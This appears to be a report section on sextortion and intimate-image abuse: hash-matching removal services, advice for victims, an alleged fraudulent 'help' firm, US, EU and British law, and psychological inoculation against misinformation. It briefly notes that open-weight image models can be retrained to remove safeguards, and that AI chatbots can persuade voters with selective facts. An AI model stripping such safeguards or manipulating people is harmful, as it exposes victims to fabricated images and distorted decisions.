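Thieves can't steal records that an organisation has already deleted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic adds 10,000 patients a year and keeps every file for 20 years. A thief who copies everything can threaten to expose 200,000 people. If the clinic could lawfully delete files after eight years, the number would fall to 80,000. Unlike backups, deletion reduces the harm if the thief publishes the files. The same applies to suppliers that hold many customers' data.

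Victims can use matching services when someone else already has their images. NCMEC's Take It Down handles sexual images of people taken when they were under 18, and StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, serves adults. The victim selects the picture on their own device, and software calculates a hash, a short code that represents it. Only the hash leaves the device, and participating platforms can compare it with the hashes of pictures that users post.

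An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so these services need one that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. For photographs, StopNCII uses a method called PDQ, which shrinks the picture and records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of these digits by chance, and that number would typically vary by about 8 if the digits were independent. A common rule treats two pictures as a match if they differ in no more than 31 digits, which allows for resizing or compression but makes accidental matches very unlikely.

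This works as well for a fabricated picture as for a real one, provided the victim has a copy. A victim who has been sent the fake as proof can register it and make that picture harder to spread, but a victim who hasn't seen it can't. But an image generator can produce a different picture of the same person within seconds, and the new picture's code won't match the first one's. The services also don't cover platforms that haven't joined, or pictures that a blackmailer emails to the victim's relatives.

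### Responding to a threat

Standard official advice is to send no money, keep the evidence, stop replying and report the threat. In *Sextortion "help" firm took $60 million from victims, FTC alleges*, Arntz (2026) recommends keeping the messages and the offender's account details. It makes sense to save these before blocking the account. Americans can report to the FBI online or on 1-800-225-5324, and young people can call NCMEC on 1-800-843-5678. NCMEC can also help get explicit images removed, according to Justice Department and FBI advice reprinted by the National Law Review.

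Nobody has good figures on what happens to people who pay blackmailers. Victims whose payment ended the matter have less reason to contact a hotline, so reported cases probably make paying look worse than it is. But the documented failures are serious. When police seized the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency found data from victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American education software company, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the data being destroyed. In May 2025, extortionists used data from the same theft to threaten individual school districts.

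Refusing to pay can also lead to publication, and official advice doesn't rule this out. But a stranger who publishes gives up his main leverage and earns nothing, while a victim who pays shows him that they can pay again. Better data may come from Australia, where larger businesses have had to report ransom payments to the government since May 2025.

Frightened victims are also easy targets for people selling false help. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the operations of a firm called Digital Forensics. Smalley (2026) reports that the firm and its affiliates allegedly took at least $60 million from sextortion victims between February 2023 and July 2026. The firm charged $1,499 to $20,000 for an initial package that supposedly included tracking down the blackmailer and notifying the police. If all the money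 came from these packages, the firm would have sold about 3,000 to 40,000 of them.

According to the complaint, staff invented transcripts of conversations with blackmailers and reused saved map coordinates, typically in Nigeria or the Philippines, as the offender's location. They adapted their sales script to each customer's fears, for example by warning soldiers about a dishonourable discharge. They also told customers that blocking the blackmailer was "the last thing you want to do", although the FBI has long advised victims to do so. The firm then allegedly did little more than block the blackmailer itself, so victims may have paid thousands of dollars for a step they could have taken in a minute for free.

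The court has not ruled on the allegations, and the company did not respond to Smalley's request for comment. The sales methods closely match the warning signs in the FBI's *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance and Using Deceptive Tactics*, such as demanding fees in advance, using scare tactics and discouraging victims from contacting the police.

### Existing crimes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

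In England and Wales, the offence of blackmail depends on the demand and the threat, so it applies whether or not an AI model wrote the message or fabricated the picture. The maximum sentence is 14 years. American federal law also prohibits trying to extort money by threatening to damage someone's reputation in a message sent across state or national borders.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, adds specific crimes for intimate images. It covers threats meant to intimidate or distress someone as well as threats made for money. These are the maximum prison terms:

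| Offence | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or forged image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forged image | 18 months | 30 months |

The Act covers a forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real picture of the victim. A threat to publish a crude fake might therefore fall outside the Act, though a demand for money would still make the threat extortion.

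The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he had harassed several women with real and AI-generated images and threats of violence. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so the sentence doesn't show what courts will do in a case involving only a forged picture. He was also in the United States, where police could arrest him.

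Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had a separate duty to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images published without consent, and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", which doesn't clearly cover a new fake of the same person. The duty excludes email and applies only to published images, so it can't help someone whose blackmailer hasn't yet shown the picture to anyone else. If a platform misses the deadline, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises victims to report it to the agency.

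The FTC (2026) reminded 15 large technology companies of these duties just before enforcement began. It then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, that they appeared to have no process for requesting removal and that continued failure could cost up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The warnings were about the missing process because the Act doesn't ban the tools themselves.

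Cole notes that critics fear the 48-hour deadline will lead to censorship. Their concern is plausible because the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but may penalize one that leaves up an unlawful picture. A politician could try to suppress an embarrassing but newsworthy picture by claiming it qualifies for removal. No published figures yet show how often platforms remove lawful material or how quickly they help victims.

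Minnesota has gone further by banning nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the ban is too broad to be constitutional.

### European and British rules

The EU AI Act, under *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

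A dating service that used AI to pose as lonely singles and take users' savings would plausibly meet every part of this test. A network of fake citizens complaining about electricity prices would be a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the posts impaired readers' decisions and were likely to cause significant harm, but most such posts seem to have few readers.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A developer breaks the rule by releasing a system meant for these purposes. It can also break the rule by releasing a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result and the safeguards are inadequate.

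This matters for compromised assistants because developers must account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that don't need "significant technical modification". If somebody retrains an open-weight image model to remove its protections, the original developer may still have complied with the law. The person who uses the altered model to make the banned material would be breaking the law, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes such use, so criminal law has to deal with cases such as a student fabricating a picture of a classmate.

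The Act also includes duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes, which kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. AI-generated text, images, sound and video must also carry a machine-readable mark. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that this rule applied from 2 August to new systems and from 2 December to older ones. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules should make honest uses easier to recognise, but a propagandist running a private model has little reason to obey them.

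The EU's code of practice of July 2025 lists four risks that developers of the most capable general models must assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act obliges developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI signed, so it has to assess manipulation in Europe even though its framework no longer tracks persuasion.

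British law concentrates on the person who makes or spreads an intimate image. Since January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, such an image without consent, even if it is fabricated. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has also been an offence to create a fabricated intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. Older law already covered realistic fabricated images of children. If police can find the offender, the creation offence allows them to act before the offender sends any threat.

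| Law | Users | Platforms | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Must not publish or threaten to publish intimate images without consent | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty for the model itself |
| EU AI Act | Must not use AI for banned manipulation or intimate fakes, apart from the exclusion for personal use | No duty to remove images under these provisions | Must not supply banned systems; must mark AI output |
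| British law | Must not create, share or threaten to share intimate fakes | Must assess and reduce the risk of illegal images | No duty under these image offences |

### When the offender is abroad

All these laws are hardest to enforce against someone in another country. Police have to identify the offender, and the other country has to agree to arrest or extradite them. In 2024 an American court sentenced two brothers extradited from Nigeria to 17 and a half years each for a sextortion scheme that led to the death of a 17-year-old in Michigan. But such investigations take so much work that few police forces could carry one out for every threat. Officers of a state security service are even harder to prosecute, because the government that would have to hand them over may have ordered the crime.

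Platforms are easier to reach. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* notes that the removal duty covers US-based platforms, so it may help victims in other countries too. The FTC can also act against companies that fail to protect people's data, even when it can't reach the thief. Its report on ransomware describes data security as part of its work against such attacks. The report also says that FTC powers extend to foreign actors who target Americans, though having those powers doesn't guarantee that the FTC can collect a fine.

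### Warning people before they are manipulated

Unlike the corrective conversation that Costello and colleagues tested, an advance warning doesn't depend on knowing who has been misled. Psychologists call this approach inoculation. People see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, such as a false choice between two options, and learn how it works. The aim is for them to recognise the technique later in a message on any subject.

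*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, in which short videos of this kind improved people's ability to recognise manipulative techniques. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts and, within a day, asked 22,632 users to identify a technique in a headline. Those who had seen an advert did about 5 percent better on average. The gain is small, but adverts can reach millions of people cheaply. The test measured recognition, so it doesn't show whether viewers became harder to persuade.

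The protection that warnings give against misinformation fades. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested this in five experiments with 11,759 participants, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Written and video warnings could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminding people of the lesson made the protection last longer. Such warnings would therefore work best shortly before a vote, as propaganda does.

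A warning can also make people distrust true information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false. After playing a game about misinformation, they believe six of the true ones and two of the false. They have become more suspicious of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) found this pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments on such games.

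It is less clear how well warnings work against a persuasive conversation. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, the AI shifted the opinions of people who knew it would try to persuade them. The experiments had no unwarned group, so they can't show whether the warning reduced the effect. A chatbot that relies on accurate but selective facts may also use none of the techniques that a short video teaches people to notice.
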